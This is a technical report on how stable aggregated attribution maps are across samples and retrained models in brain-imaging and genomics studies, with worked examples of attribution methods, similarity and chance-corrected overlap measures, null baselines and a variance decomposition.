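# Robustness of population-level explanations: how stable aggregated attribution maps are across samples and models

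## What a population-level explanation is and how one is made

A population-level explanation shows which parts of the input a machine-learning model relies on across a group of people or images. For each person or image, researchers compute an attribution map, which scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction of one model. They then combine these maps into a single population map. In brain imaging, the features are usually voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), and the population map is a picture of a brain with some areas coloured in. In genomics, the features are genes, and the population map is closer to a ranked list. The result depends on who was in the sample, the particular model that training produced, and many processing choices. A map that changes little when these change is robust, or stable.

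### Attribution maps

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the model predicts 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 come from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. Those two contributions form an attribution map with two features. One could also report the coefficients, 1.05 and 10, which rank the second investment higher because an extra dollar would earn more there. Multiplying the coefficients by the amounts invested gives the contribution of the dollars already invested.

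The coefficients are the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that computing gradients for every feature takes one or a few passes through a neural network, whereas methods that alter the input need at least as many runs as there are features. Gradients are also noisy, and several methods refine them. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, as in the 105,000 above. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input (often all zeros) to the real one, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature, so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies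 of the same input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the model's output score backward through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. For example, a neuron with relevance 5 that received signals of 6 and 4 passes back 3 and 2. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer, so the finished map sums to the model's output. Ancona and colleagues show that the common ε version of LRP satisfies this rule when the network has no constant (bias) terms and its activation functions map zero to zero. DeepLIFT, a related method, distributes the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input.

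Occlusion measures the importance of an image patch from outside the model. The researcher covers the patch, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. The result depends strongly on the size of the patch and on whether features can substitute for each other. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two brain regions looks shrunken, and both do. Covering one region leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores both at zero. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, handle this case better. They average the change a feature makes over every order in which the features could be added. Each region comes first in half of the orders and adds 1 only then, so each scores 0.5. Exact computation is impractical for images, so researchers usually use an approximation called SHAP. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) point out in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that SHAP assumes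 features are independent and may therefore test the model on inputs that no real person would produce.

Ancona and colleagues prove that for a linear model like the investment formula, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and one-feature-at-a-time occlusion all return the same map if the baseline is zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the coefficients instead. For a deep network even the first five can differ, and disagreement between methods can survive averaging. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compared maps for multiple sclerosis patients with those for healthy people, using one model that predicts age from brain scans. The LRP maps indicated that the model relied more on the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, in patients, while the SmoothGrad maps indicated that it relied on them less. *MAC-Net*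 (2026), a model of cognitive scores, produced nearly identical feature rankings under Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient × Input. These three methods are close variants of one calculation, as Ancona and colleagues had shown, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### From many maps to one

Once the method is fixed, the population map M is an average over n people:

M = (1/n) · [g(R₁) + g(R₂) + … + g(Rₙ)]

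Here R₁ is the first person's attribution map, and g stands for everything the researcher does to a map before averaging. The researcher's main choices are which n people to include and what to use for g.

Lopatina, Ropele and colleagues (2020) averaged attribution maps across people in *Investigation of Deep-Learning-Driven Identification of Multiple Sclerosis Patients Based on Susceptibility-Weighted Images*. Susceptibility-weighted imaging is a type of MRI that is sensitive to iron and shows veins clearly. The team trained a small convolutional network to distinguish 66 patients from 66 healthy volunteers, using one two-dimensional image per person and holding back half of each group for testing. To choose an attribution method, they overwrote the test images piece by piece, starting with the most relevant piece, and measured how fast the classification score dropped. DeepLIFT did slightly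 better than LRP and much better than plain gradients. They then registered all subjects to one reference subject, smoothed each map with a 5 × 5 voxel kernel, and averaged the maps of correctly classified patients and volunteers separately.

Lopatina and colleagues left the people whom the network had misclassified out of their population map. *Rhamba* (2026), a model for resting-state brain activity, does the same on the grounds that explanations of correct predictions are more reliable. *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* reports that confident classifications generally come with more pronounced and less diffuse maps, so dropping the errors probably sharpens the average. But the sharper map then describes the model only where it succeeds, and the people it fails on may be the ones with an unusual form of the disease.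 The filter also makes the sample depend on the model. A retrained network will misclassify different people, so the two population maps will be averages over different groups, even if nothing else has changed. With accuracies between 91 and 95 percent, Lopatina and colleagues would have lost only three to six of their 66 test subjects this way, but the loss grows quickly on harder tasks. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* avoids the problem by averaging over all subjects and all classifiers.

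Brain maps have to be aligned before they are averaged, because a voxel at given coordinates lies in different tissue in different heads. Gene-level data don't need this step, since each gene is the same column in everyone's data. Researchers compute a warp from each person's scan to a common brain, usually a standard template such as MNI152, and apply it to that person's attribution map. Lopatina and colleagues used one of their own subjects as the common brain, so everyone else's relevance is shown on that person's anatomy. In their individual maps, most relevance fell on veins and the voxels beside them. Because veins run differently in each person, the average can at best show the zones where relevant veins tend to lie.

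Removing the skull from the scans may affect the mean map more than registering them does. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* compares mean maps from differently prepared inputs, with every map warped to MNI152 before averaging. The strongest relevance fell on the scalp and skull when the skull was left in the images, and on the cortex and the border between brain and fluid when it was removed. Registering the input images linearly, nonlinearly or not at all made little visible difference.

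*Scale.* An average of raw maps gives the most weight to the people with the largest numbers. Suppose a group contains the investor from above, a second one just like her, and a third who put 50,000 dollars into the second investment and nothing into the first. Their maps are (105,000, 10,000) twice and (0, 500,000) once. The raw average is (70,000, 173,333), which makes the second investment look more important. If each map is first divided by its own total, the average is (0.61, 0.39), and the first investment leads. Both answers are correct, but the raw average describes where the group's money comes from, while the scaled one describes the typical investor.

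In brain imaging, attribution maps can differ in scale because brains differ in size. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) note in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* that LRP's conservation rule spreads the relevance for the same prediction over more voxels in a larger brain, so a brain with a fifth more voxels gets a sixth less relevance per voxel. To compare people, they used a region's summed relevance instead of its mean. Maps from different models also differ in scale, and *Rhamba* applied a global normalisation to the maps from five training runs before averaging them. *A deep learning model for brain age prediction* normalised only after averaging, which makes the map easier to read but doesn't change how much each individual contributes to it.

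Most attribution methods produce negative as well as positive scores. In the brain-age model of Hofmann and colleagues, a negative voxel is evidence that the person is younger than the sample mean. In *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions*, it is evidence against multiple sclerosis, and some voxels inside lesions have negative scores. If a region scores +3 in half the people and −3 in the other half, the signed average is zero and the region disappears from the population map, although the model used it in everyone. Averaging the absolute values gives 3, which keeps the region on the map but hides the direction of its effect. Lopatina and colleagues kept the sign, while *A deep learning model for brain age prediction* takes absolute values. *Rhamba* squares the scores, which also gives more weight to extreme individuals. If one person scores 10 on a feature and nine others score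 1, that person supplies 53 percent of the plain average and 92 percent of the average of squares.

Smoothing each map with a Gaussian kernel makes up for imperfect alignment, because peaks that are a few millimetres apart overlap after the blur. The kernel's width also sets the size of the smallest structure that the population map can show. The kernel of Lopatina and colleagues covered about 5 millimetres. *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* uses one that is 3 millimetres wide at half its height, while *Identification of texture MRI brain abnormalities on first-episode psychosis* uses a 10-millimetre filter, which is wide enough to merge neighbouring structures. Signed maps can be smoothed before or after averaging with the same result. If absolute values or squares are taken, the order matters, because smoothing before that step lets adjacent positive and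 negative voxels cancel.

When each person contributes several maps, the researcher can pool them all or average within each person first. Pooling gives more weight to people with more usable scans. *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data* averages within people and then across them. Researchers then apply a threshold to almost every published map. Lopatina and colleagues show the highest 5 percent of positive voxels and the lowest 5 percent of negative voxels, and the Alzheimer's study of women and men shows the top 10 percent of relevance values. A percentage cut-off always highlights some areas, even on a map of pure noise, and a region that falls from just above the cut-off to just below it disappears from the map.

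### Stable against what

In the multiple sclerosis study, Lopatina and colleagues checked their maps by training a separate network on each of five echo times, the delays at which an MRI scanner reads the signal. Accuracy hardly differed between the networks. The population maps for patients put relevance on the same two broad areas, around the front of the ventricles and at the back of the brain, but the strongest relevance was at the back for the third echo and at the front for the fifth. In a network trained on all five echoes together, relevance at the front was considerably weaker. The abstract describes the pattern as stable, which is fair for the broad areas but hard to defend for which area matters most. The team compared the maps by eye and reported no agreement score, so the study cannot settle how stable they are. Each comparison also changed both the images and the network, so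 the differences could come from either or both.

People mean three things by a stable explanation. The first is that a single map changes only a little when its input changes a little. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, call this continuity and describe a study that tested it by slightly perturbing 50 images and measuring how much each map changed. The second is that the population map stays similar in a new sample of people. The third is that it stays similar when the model is retrained, which may start from different random numbers and produce a different network.

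We can infer little from continuity about the other two kinds of stability. The investment formula is fully continuous, since an extra dollar changes the map by at most ten. But refitting the formula to other people's savings may change its coefficients, and therefore every map. Conversely, individual maps may fluctuate while their average stays stable, because the fluctuations cancel out. Only stability across people and across models affects whether someone else's study would produce the same population map, so the rest of this report covers those two.

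Researchers can apply an already trained model to a new sample of people, as in *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, where the lateral ventricles had the highest average relevance in every cohort examined. They can also train on the new sample, in which case the model changes too.

Researchers use population maps to check software, but they also read them as findings about the world. *The hemodynamic response function as a type 2 diabetes biomarker* thresholds an average map to identify six brain areas, including the insula, the cerebellum and the thalamus. Lopatina and colleagues used their average maps to choose two of the three areas they tested for differences between patients with multiple sclerosis and volunteers. They concluded that veins in certain parts of the brain may help to identify the disease, but added that the pattern might be specific to their limited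 group of patients. Anyone who reads such a map as a finding about multiple sclerosis is assuming that another hundred patients and another training run would have produced much the same map.

Few studies test that assumption. Munroe and colleagues searched four literature databases for peer-reviewed work that applied interpretable deep learning to human brain scans (MRI, CT and PET, but no electrical or magnetic recordings). Of the 75 studies they included, 62 did not evaluate robustness. The other 13 varied the training data, the preparation of the scans, or the model and its settings, but seldom more than one or two of these. The count covers only neural networks in one field, up to early 2024 at the latest, and it does not show that the untested maps were unstable. The field has since grown, and Rahman and colleagues drew on about 409 neuroimaging studies published between 2017 and 2025.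 They found that explanations vary considerably with the attribution method, the choice of model and its random starting values, and they warn against treating explanations as new scientific insights without rigorous validation.

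## How agreement between maps is measured

Lopatina and colleagues compared their population maps by eye. Quantifying the agreement requires a similarity measure, and the usual measures can give conflicting results for the same two maps. Some use all the scores, while others use only the order of the features or the places where each map is strongest.

### The measures

Let a = (a₁, …, aₚ) and b = (b₁, …, bₚ) be two population maps over the same p features. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them:

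L2(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₚ − bₚ)²]

It is zero for identical maps and has no upper limit. It also depends on the units of the scores, so a distance of 7 means little until we know how large the maps are. Cosine similarity removes the units by dividing by the length of each map, ‖a‖ and ‖b‖, which is its L2 distance from a map of zeros:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₚbₚ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two maps lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying either map by a positive number doesn't change it. The Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean from its scores, so adding the same amount to every score in a map doesn't change the correlation either.

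The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no two features tie, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 · (d₁² + … + dₚ²) / [p(p² − 1)]

where d₁ is the difference between the first feature's ranks in the two maps. It discards the sizes of the scores, which makes a large difference when one feature dominates. The maps (100, 4, 3, 2, 1) and (100, 1, 2, 3, 4) have a Pearson correlation of 0.999, because the first feature outweighs everything else. Their Spearman correlation is 0, because the other four features come in reverse order. On a list of 20,000 genes the same property can mislead in the other direction. If most genes have scores near zero, their order is mostly noise, and Spearman gives a reshuffle among them as much weight as one among the leading genes.

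With more than two maps, researchers usually average the measure over all pairs. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings* that the average Spearman correlation has an expected value of zero for random rankings, however many features there are. With the Canberra distance, which some gene studies use, the stability of random rankings rises with the number of features, so researchers can't use it to compare lists of different lengths.

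Most readers of a population map look only at its coloured areas, and overlap measures compare only those. Let Sₖ and Tₖ be the sets of the k highest-scoring features in the two maps. Then

Dice = 2 · |Sₖ ∩ Tₖ| / (|Sₖ| + |Tₖ|)

Jaccard = |Sₖ ∩ Tₖ| / |Sₖ ∪ Tₖ|

When both sets have k members, Dice is the top-k overlap, the share of the k features that the maps have in common. Jaccard equals Dice / (2 − Dice), so it contains the same information but gives lower values when the overlap is partial. For example, a Dice of 0.5 is a Jaccard of 0.33. Both measures ignore differences in score among the top k features and count a feature ranked k + 1 as a complete miss. For signed maps, the researcher also has to decide whether "highest" means most positive or largest in absolute value.

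Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, reduce the dependence on a single cut-off by using the average overlap, which is the mean of the top-1, top-2, … and top-k overlaps. The top-ranked feature counts in every term, so disagreement about it lowers the score most. They also use a top-k version of Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of features that two lists rank in opposite orders.

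None of these measures takes account of how far apart the features are. Two thin parallel strips of voxels, one in each map and 2 millimetres apart, have a Dice of 0, just as they would if they lay in opposite hemispheres. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any highlighted voxel in either map to the nearest highlighted voxel in the other. It is about 2 millimetres for the two strips, but one stray voxel 60 millimetres from the rest raises it to 60 millimetres, even if all the other voxels coincide.

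Researchers can also average the scores within each region of a brain atlas, list the top regions of each map, and report the percentage that match. This is top-k overlap with regions as the features, so it has the same weaknesses at the cut-off.

Suppose a map over five regions is A = (5, 4, 3, 2, 1), and three retrained models produce 2A, A + 10 and (5, 3, 4, 2, 1), which swaps the values of the second and third regions. The three maps' agreement scores with A are as follows.

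| Measure | 2A | A + 10 | (5, 3, 4, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 7.4 | 22.4 | 1.4 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Top-2 Dice | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The map with the swap is the closest to A by L2 distance but the furthest by top-2 overlap, since the other two maps have the same top two regions as A. For the same pair of maps, one paper could correctly report a correlation of 0.9 and call the map stable, while another could correctly report that retraining replaced one of the two leading regions and call it unstable. The choice of k also matters, since the top-1 and top-3 overlaps of this pair are both 1. The measure should match the claim, so a paper that names two leading regions needs to report the top-2 overlap, because the correlation over all regions can be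 high even when one of those two has changed.

### What brain-imaging studies have used

Munroe and colleagues list numerical measures for eight of the 13 neuroimaging studies that tested robustness.

| What the model predicted | What changed between maps | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, with attention maps | Dataset | Correlation |
| Alzheimer's disease, with perturbation methods | Dataset; model settings; cross-validation fold and starting values | Cosine similarity |
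| Alzheimer's disease, with several attribution methods | Starting values | L2 norm; agreement on top regions |
| Autism | Model settings | Number of important regions |
| Age | Model within an ensemble | Dice; Hausdorff distance |
| Sex | Cross-validation fold | Agreement on top regions |
| Disease, from functional MRI | Cross-validation fold | Correlation; Dice |
| Cognitive and clinical scores | Cross-validation fold | Mean inner product |

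The results of these studies are hard to compare. Only two of the eight changed the dataset, and those two used different measures. The mean inner product leaves out cosine similarity's division by the maps' lengths, so the two measures are equal only if all maps have length 1. The number of important regions is the weakest measure in the table, because two maps can each have ten important regions and share none.

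The attention maps, which show the weights a network learned to give to different places in the image, came from two separate groups of patients and volunteers. Their correlation was 0.59, so a linear fit on one map would account for about a third of the variation in the other (0.59² ≈ 0.35). The correlation was statistically significant, but that only means it is unlikely to be zero, which is weak evidence of agreement between two maps of the same organ.

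### What inflates agreement

Empty background can make maps that disagree appear to agree. The maps (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) rank five regions in opposite orders, and their Pearson correlation is −1. With five added background features that score zero in both maps, the correlation rises to 0.38, and with fifteen it reaches 0.54. The maps agree only in placing more relevance inside the head than in the air around it. Researchers can avoid this problem by computing correlations only inside a brain mask. A mask doesn't help with cosine similarity, which is 0.64 for this pair with or without the background. Cosine similarity can't be negative when all scores are positive, so it can be fairly high even for maps with exactly opposite rankings.

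Inside the mask, the maps still reflect the anatomy that brains share. Under Gradient × Input, dark fluid tends to get small scores whatever the model has learned, because its voxels have low values. Other methods highlight edges. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, and many attribution methods kept highlighting edges, much as a simple edge detector would. Aligning brains before averaging also aligns these edges, so two population maps can agree on the outline of the ventricles without agreeing on anything about the disease.

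Smoothing raises the correlation between maps because it removes noise that differs between them and keeps the broad pattern they share. Suppose each voxel's score is the sum of a shared signal with variance 1 and independent noise with variance 4. Two such maps have a correlation of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the blur averages 16 neighbouring voxels with the same signal, the noise variance drops to 0.25 and the correlation rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8, although neither model has changed. Averaging the voxels in each atlas region has the same effect, which is larger for coarser atlases. This is legitimate if the claim is about regions, but the 0.8 doesn't measure agreement between individual voxels, since two maps that highlight opposite ends of the hippocampus can give it the same regional score.

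Smoothing also makes sizeable correlations between unrelated maps more common. For two unrelated maps with n independent values, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which would be 0.001 for a million independent voxels. If smoothing leaves the equivalent of 400 independent patches, the standard deviation is 0.05, and about one comparison in twenty gives a correlation beyond ±0.1. A significance test that counts voxels as independent would make a correlation of 0.1 look like overwhelming evidence.

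Agreement also rises when both maps come from the same test subjects. Both maps then include the same unusual heads and registration errors, so the comparison tests whether the map is stable under retraining, but not whether it is stable in a new sample of people. Shared training data also raises agreement. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on four fifths of the people, and any two models share three quarters of their training data. With ten folds, they share eight ninths. Half of the studies in the table compared maps across folds, which is an easier test than training on two separate groups.

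### Overlap by chance

If two maps each select k of p features at random, each feature in the first selection has a k/p chance of being in the second. The expected number of shared features is therefore k²/p. With 100 regions and k = 10, the expected overlap is one region, or a Dice of 0.1. Random pairs share three or more regions 6 percent of the time, and four or more less than 1 percent of the time. The chance level of Dice is k/p, so it grows with the share of the map displayed. Two random maps that each show their top half will have a Dice of about 0.5.

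In the five-region example, two random top-2 lists share 0.8 regions on average, which makes the chance level of Dice 0.4. The observed 0.5 is barely higher. The usual correction subtracts the chance level from the number of shared features and divides by the largest possible excess:

corrected overlap = (shared − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

It gives 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical lists. For the top-2 lists it gives (1 − 0.8) / (2 − 0.8) = 0.17.

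Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extend this correction to any number of runs, including runs that select different numbers of features. They found at least 15 stability measures in the literature and warn that researchers may drift towards the one that makes their method look most stable. To judge the measures, they set out five requirements. A measure should be defined for sets of any size, fall as the selections vary more, and stay within fixed limits. It should reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and it should have a constant expected value for random selections. None of the 15 met all five, so they proposed a new one:

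Φ = 1 − (mean of s² over all features) / [(k̄/p) · (1 − k̄/p)]

Here k̄ is the average number of features selected per run, and s² measures how inconsistently the runs select a given feature. If a share q of the M runs select it, then s² = M/(M − 1) · q(1 − q), which is zero when all runs select the feature or none do. The denominator is the value that random selection would produce on average.

Suppose three runs on the five regions select {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. All three select region 1, two select region 2, one selects region 3, and none selects region 4 or 5. The values of s² for regions 1 to 5 are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.133. The denominator is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24, so Φ = 0.44. The average Dice over the three pairs of runs is 0.67.

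Nogueira and colleagues show that Φ equals Fleiss' kappa, an older statistic that measures how much several doctors agree when they sort patients into two categories. They adopt a conventional scale from the literature on kappa, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. Because the two statistics are equal, they can also calculate confidence intervals for Φ. In three simulated cases with 100 runs, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 94 percent of the time.

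It is easy to read too much into those intervals when the runs come from bootstrap samples, which researchers draw with replacement from the people in their own dataset. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (Jiang, Haiminen and colleagues, 2020) recommends this approach for data on gut and other microbes, because researchers usually have only one dataset. More bootstrap samples make the interval narrower but add no new people, so the interval shows how precisely the researcher has measured stability within that dataset. Results from another hospital's patients may differ by more than the interval suggests.

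Dice and Φ can understate agreement when features are correlated. If two neighbouring regions carry almost the same information, one run may select the first and another run the second. Both measures count this as a disagreement, although the two models may be using the same signal. Adjusted measures give partial credit for similar features. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several adjusted measures on all 16,384 pairs of feature sets that can be formed from seven features. All of them differed strongly from the unadjusted measure. The only adjusted measure without a correction for chance also differed strongly from the other adjusted measures, so measures that give partial credit still need the correction.

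### Null comparisons

The formula k²/p assumes that every feature is equally likely to rank in the top k. This is false for brain maps, where voxels at the edge of a ventricle may tend to rank high in any model and neighbouring voxels have correlated scores. Researchers therefore need to measure the chance level of agreement by producing maps that contain no information about the disease and checking how well they agree.

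One way to get a baseline for agreement is to compute population maps from untrained networks, using the same architecture, attribution method, people and processing as for the trained ones. If the maps from two untrained networks have a correlation of 0.6, then a correlation of 0.7 between the maps from two trained networks is mostly due to anatomy and method. Munroe and colleagues describe using randomised weights for a related purpose, to check whether a map depends on the model at all.

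Another way is to train networks on shuffled labels, so that each scan is paired with another person's diagnosis. This removes the link to the disease but keeps everything that training extracts from the scans themselves. Jiang and colleagues use a version for single features, known as Altmann's test. They shuffle the outcome many times, train a new random forest (a model made of many decision trees) each time, and count how often a feature's importance exceeds its original value. If that happens in 3 of 100 shuffles, the p-value is 0.03. To test agreement between maps, one would train two networks, each on its own shuffle, and compare their maps. If both networks had the same shuffle, they might memorise the same false labels and produce similar maps as a result. A hundred such comparisons require 200 training runs, which take little compute for random forests but a lot for networks that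 process whole brain scans.

Permutations that preserve spatial smoothness need no retraining. The researcher can project a map of the cortex onto a sphere and rotate it by a random angle, which moves its patches but keeps their size and shape, whereas shuffling individual voxels would break up the patches and produce the unrealistically narrow scatter of 0.001 from above. For a whole brain volume, the researcher can use random noise blurred to the smoothness of the real map. Comparing one real map with a thousand such substitutes for the other shows which correlations smoothness alone can produce. But a rotated map no longer follows the folds of the brain, so two maps can easily exceed this baseline just because they share an anatomy. Untrained networks are therefore the more demanding comparison for population maps.

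### Separability of scores

All the measures so far compare finished maps. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, published in August 2026, start from single features and ask whether their scores are far enough apart to support a ranking. They repeat the attribution many times, so that each feature has a distribution of scores instead of one score. The separation of two features with distributions f and g is

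d(f, g) = 1 − ∫ min(f, g) / ∫ max(f, g)

The separation between two features is 0 if their distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features has a separation of at least 0.9. Two bell curves of equal width reach this threshold when their means are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

In the five-region map A, neighbouring regions differ by 1. If each score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.3, neighbouring regions have a separation of 0.95 and the whole ranking is stable. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the separation drops to 0.81, and not even the order of the top two regions counts as stable. A correlation between two maps wouldn't show which part of the ranking is unstable.

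Conti and colleagues tested the measure on four tabular datasets, with 50 repeats for each of 50 individuals. They compared SHAP with two other methods and a baseline of random scores. SHAP generally had the most stable rankings, and its scores hardly varied on two of the datasets. The threshold of 0.9 is a choice, and lowering it makes every ranking look more stable. They also propose a version for groups, which requires only that the top k features be clearly separated from the rest. With LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, the top six features in the customer churn dataset passed this test for about 60 percent of individuals, and the top four for only about 30 percent. A researcher could use this version to set a map's threshold at a real gap in the scores.

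Each repeat in these experiments reran the attribution method on the same input and model. LRP and Gradient × Input involve no randomness, so they would get a perfect result however much their maps change after retraining. For population maps, the repeats would have to come from retrained models or new samples of people. Even then, the measure can miss a stable ranking of regions. Suppose two regions score (5, 4) in one run, (10, 8) in the next and (15, 12) in a third. The first region scores higher every time, but the two distributions overlap heavily because the scale changes from run to run. Scaling each map before the comparison removes the problem in this example.

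### What a robustness report should state

A study should first state which of these differed between the maps and which stayed the same: the people whose maps were averaged, the people in the training data, the random starting values, and the processing. "Stable across five models" can mean that the models were trained from five starting values on the same data, on five overlapping folds, or on data from five hospitals. The study should also give the number of people and runs, the mask, the amount of smoothing, the size of the regions, and how negative scores were handled, since each can affect the measured agreement as much as the model does.

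The measure should be reported with its settings, especially k, and ideally the researcher chooses both before seeing the maps. Using both a Spearman correlation over all features and a chance-corrected overlap of the top k, for example, would reveal most of the conflicts in the five-region example. Each value should be reported with the same value for untrained networks or shuffled labels, and with an interval that reflects the number of independent runs. Ten maps form 45 pairs, but treating these as 45 separate observations makes the interval too narrow, because the pairs share the same ten maps.

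A single agreement score doesn't show which regions are reliable. Gan, Ji and colleagues argue that an attribution map should come with a confidence interval and a significance test for every feature. Their method repeatedly adds noise to one input and counts how often a feature's score exceeds a threshold. If the feature's median score were exactly at the threshold, this would happen half the time. The same count can be made across retrained models. A region whose median score is at the threshold would exceed it in nine or more of ten runs about 1 percent of the time, so among 100 such regions, about one would be expected to do so by chance.

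A sufficient report can be short. For example, it might state that the researchers split 800 people at random into two halves, trained ten networks on each half, and averaged the maps of 100 further people per half. It could then report that the two population maps shared seven of their ten highest-scoring regions, out of 100 regions in total, compared with one for random selection and four for untrained networks.

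## Why the map changes when the people or the model change

A low agreement score shows that two population maps differ, but not why. The maps may average different people, come from different models, or both. Knowing the cause helps a researcher decide whether to recruit more people or train more models to get a more stable map. A simple formula for one feature's score shows how much each would help.

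### The variance of a population map

Take one feature, such as the relevance of the hippocampus, and write its score for one person under one model as

score = common value + person effect + model effect + remainder

The common value is the feature's average over all the people and models the study could have used. The person effect is how far the feature's score for this person is above or below the common value under every model, perhaps because her hippocampus has shrunk more than most people's. The model effect is how far this model scores the feature above or below the common value in everybody, perhaps because training led it to rely on the hippocampus more than on the amygdala next to it. The remainder is specific to the combination of person and model.

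If these effects are independent and have variances P, M and E, the average over n people and k models has a variance of

P/n + M/k + E/(nk)

Averaging over n people partly cancels their different person effects. If all the maps come from one model, however, they share the same model effect, so averaging does not reduce it. With P = 4, M = 1 and E = 4, the formula gives the following values.

| People | Models | P/n | M/k | E/(nk) | Variance |
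|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.002 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.111 |

Using ten times as many models reduces the variance by 89 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for ten times as many people. People differ from each other much more than models do in this example, but averaging over 400 people already cancels out most of those differences.

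The usual error bars leave out the variation between models. A researcher with 400 people and one model would probably calculate the standard error from the spread across people, which gives √(8/400) = 0.14. The true standard deviation of the average is √1.02 = 1.01, about seven times as large. The error bar correctly describes how much the map would change with 400 other people and the same model, but not how much it would change if another team trained its own model.

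The ten models in the table each have their own training data. Averaging ten runs on one training set reduces the variance less, because the runs all share that set's peculiarities. Suppose the model variance of 1 consists of 0.4 from the training set and 0.6 from the run. Ten runs on the same set then leave a variance of 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46, compared with 0.1 for ten models with separate training sets. Even a thousand runs would leave slightly more than 0.4. Cross-validation falls in between because its training sets partly overlap.

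The formula assumes that people are independent of each other. This assumption fails if they all come from one hospital, because the hospital's scanner affects all their maps in the same way. Recruiting more patients there doesn't remove the scanner's effect.

To estimate the model's share, a researcher can compute population maps of the same people under two models. At each feature, half the squared difference between the maps estimates M + E/n, which is close to M if n is large. A single estimate is very noisy, but an average over many features or pairs of models is usable.

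The formula also gives the expected correlation between whole maps. If the common values vary across features with variance S, and each map has the variance V from the table at every feature, two maps made from separate people and separate models should have a correlation of about S/(S + V). For S = 2, this correlation is 0.66 with 400 people and one model per map, 0.67 with 4,000 people and one model, and 0.95 with 400 people and ten models.

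### What goes into each term

The person term includes differences in anatomy, age, disease stage and anything else that makes one scan differ from another. It shrinks with n only if the new people come from the same population. If patients fall into subgroups with different maps, a sample with a different mix of subgroups will have a different average map, however large the sample is.

The model term depends partly on the training data. A network trained on different people learns different weights, and in a small dataset a few unusual patients can noticeably influence them. Training also involves chance, because the network starts from random weights and processes the scans in random order. Many training procedures also switch off random neurons (dropout) or randomly shift and flip the scans. Two runs with identical settings can therefore end with different weights that predict about equally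 well.

Hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training or computing the map, affect every run in the same way, so repeating the run doesn't reveal their influence. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues, 2019) explains an Alzheimer's network with masks that show which voxels the network needs for its diagnosis. One setting controls how strongly the method penalises large masks. Three of the four values tested produced masks with cosine similarities of at least 0.97 to each other. The fourth produced a mask that spread over nearly the whole brain, and its similarity to the others was only 0.32 to 0.37. The team chose its final settings partly by looking at the masks. This is hard to avoid when no correct mask exists for comparison, but it can bias a map towards what the researcher expects to see.

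Preprocessing also affects the maps. Removing the skull from the scans can change where relevance is strongest, as the mean maps described earlier showed. The choice of brain atlas can also matter. Munroe and colleagues describe a study of autism in which using a finer or coarser atlas changed which features came out as important. Two teams could use the same data and network code and still publish different maps if they prepared the scans differently.

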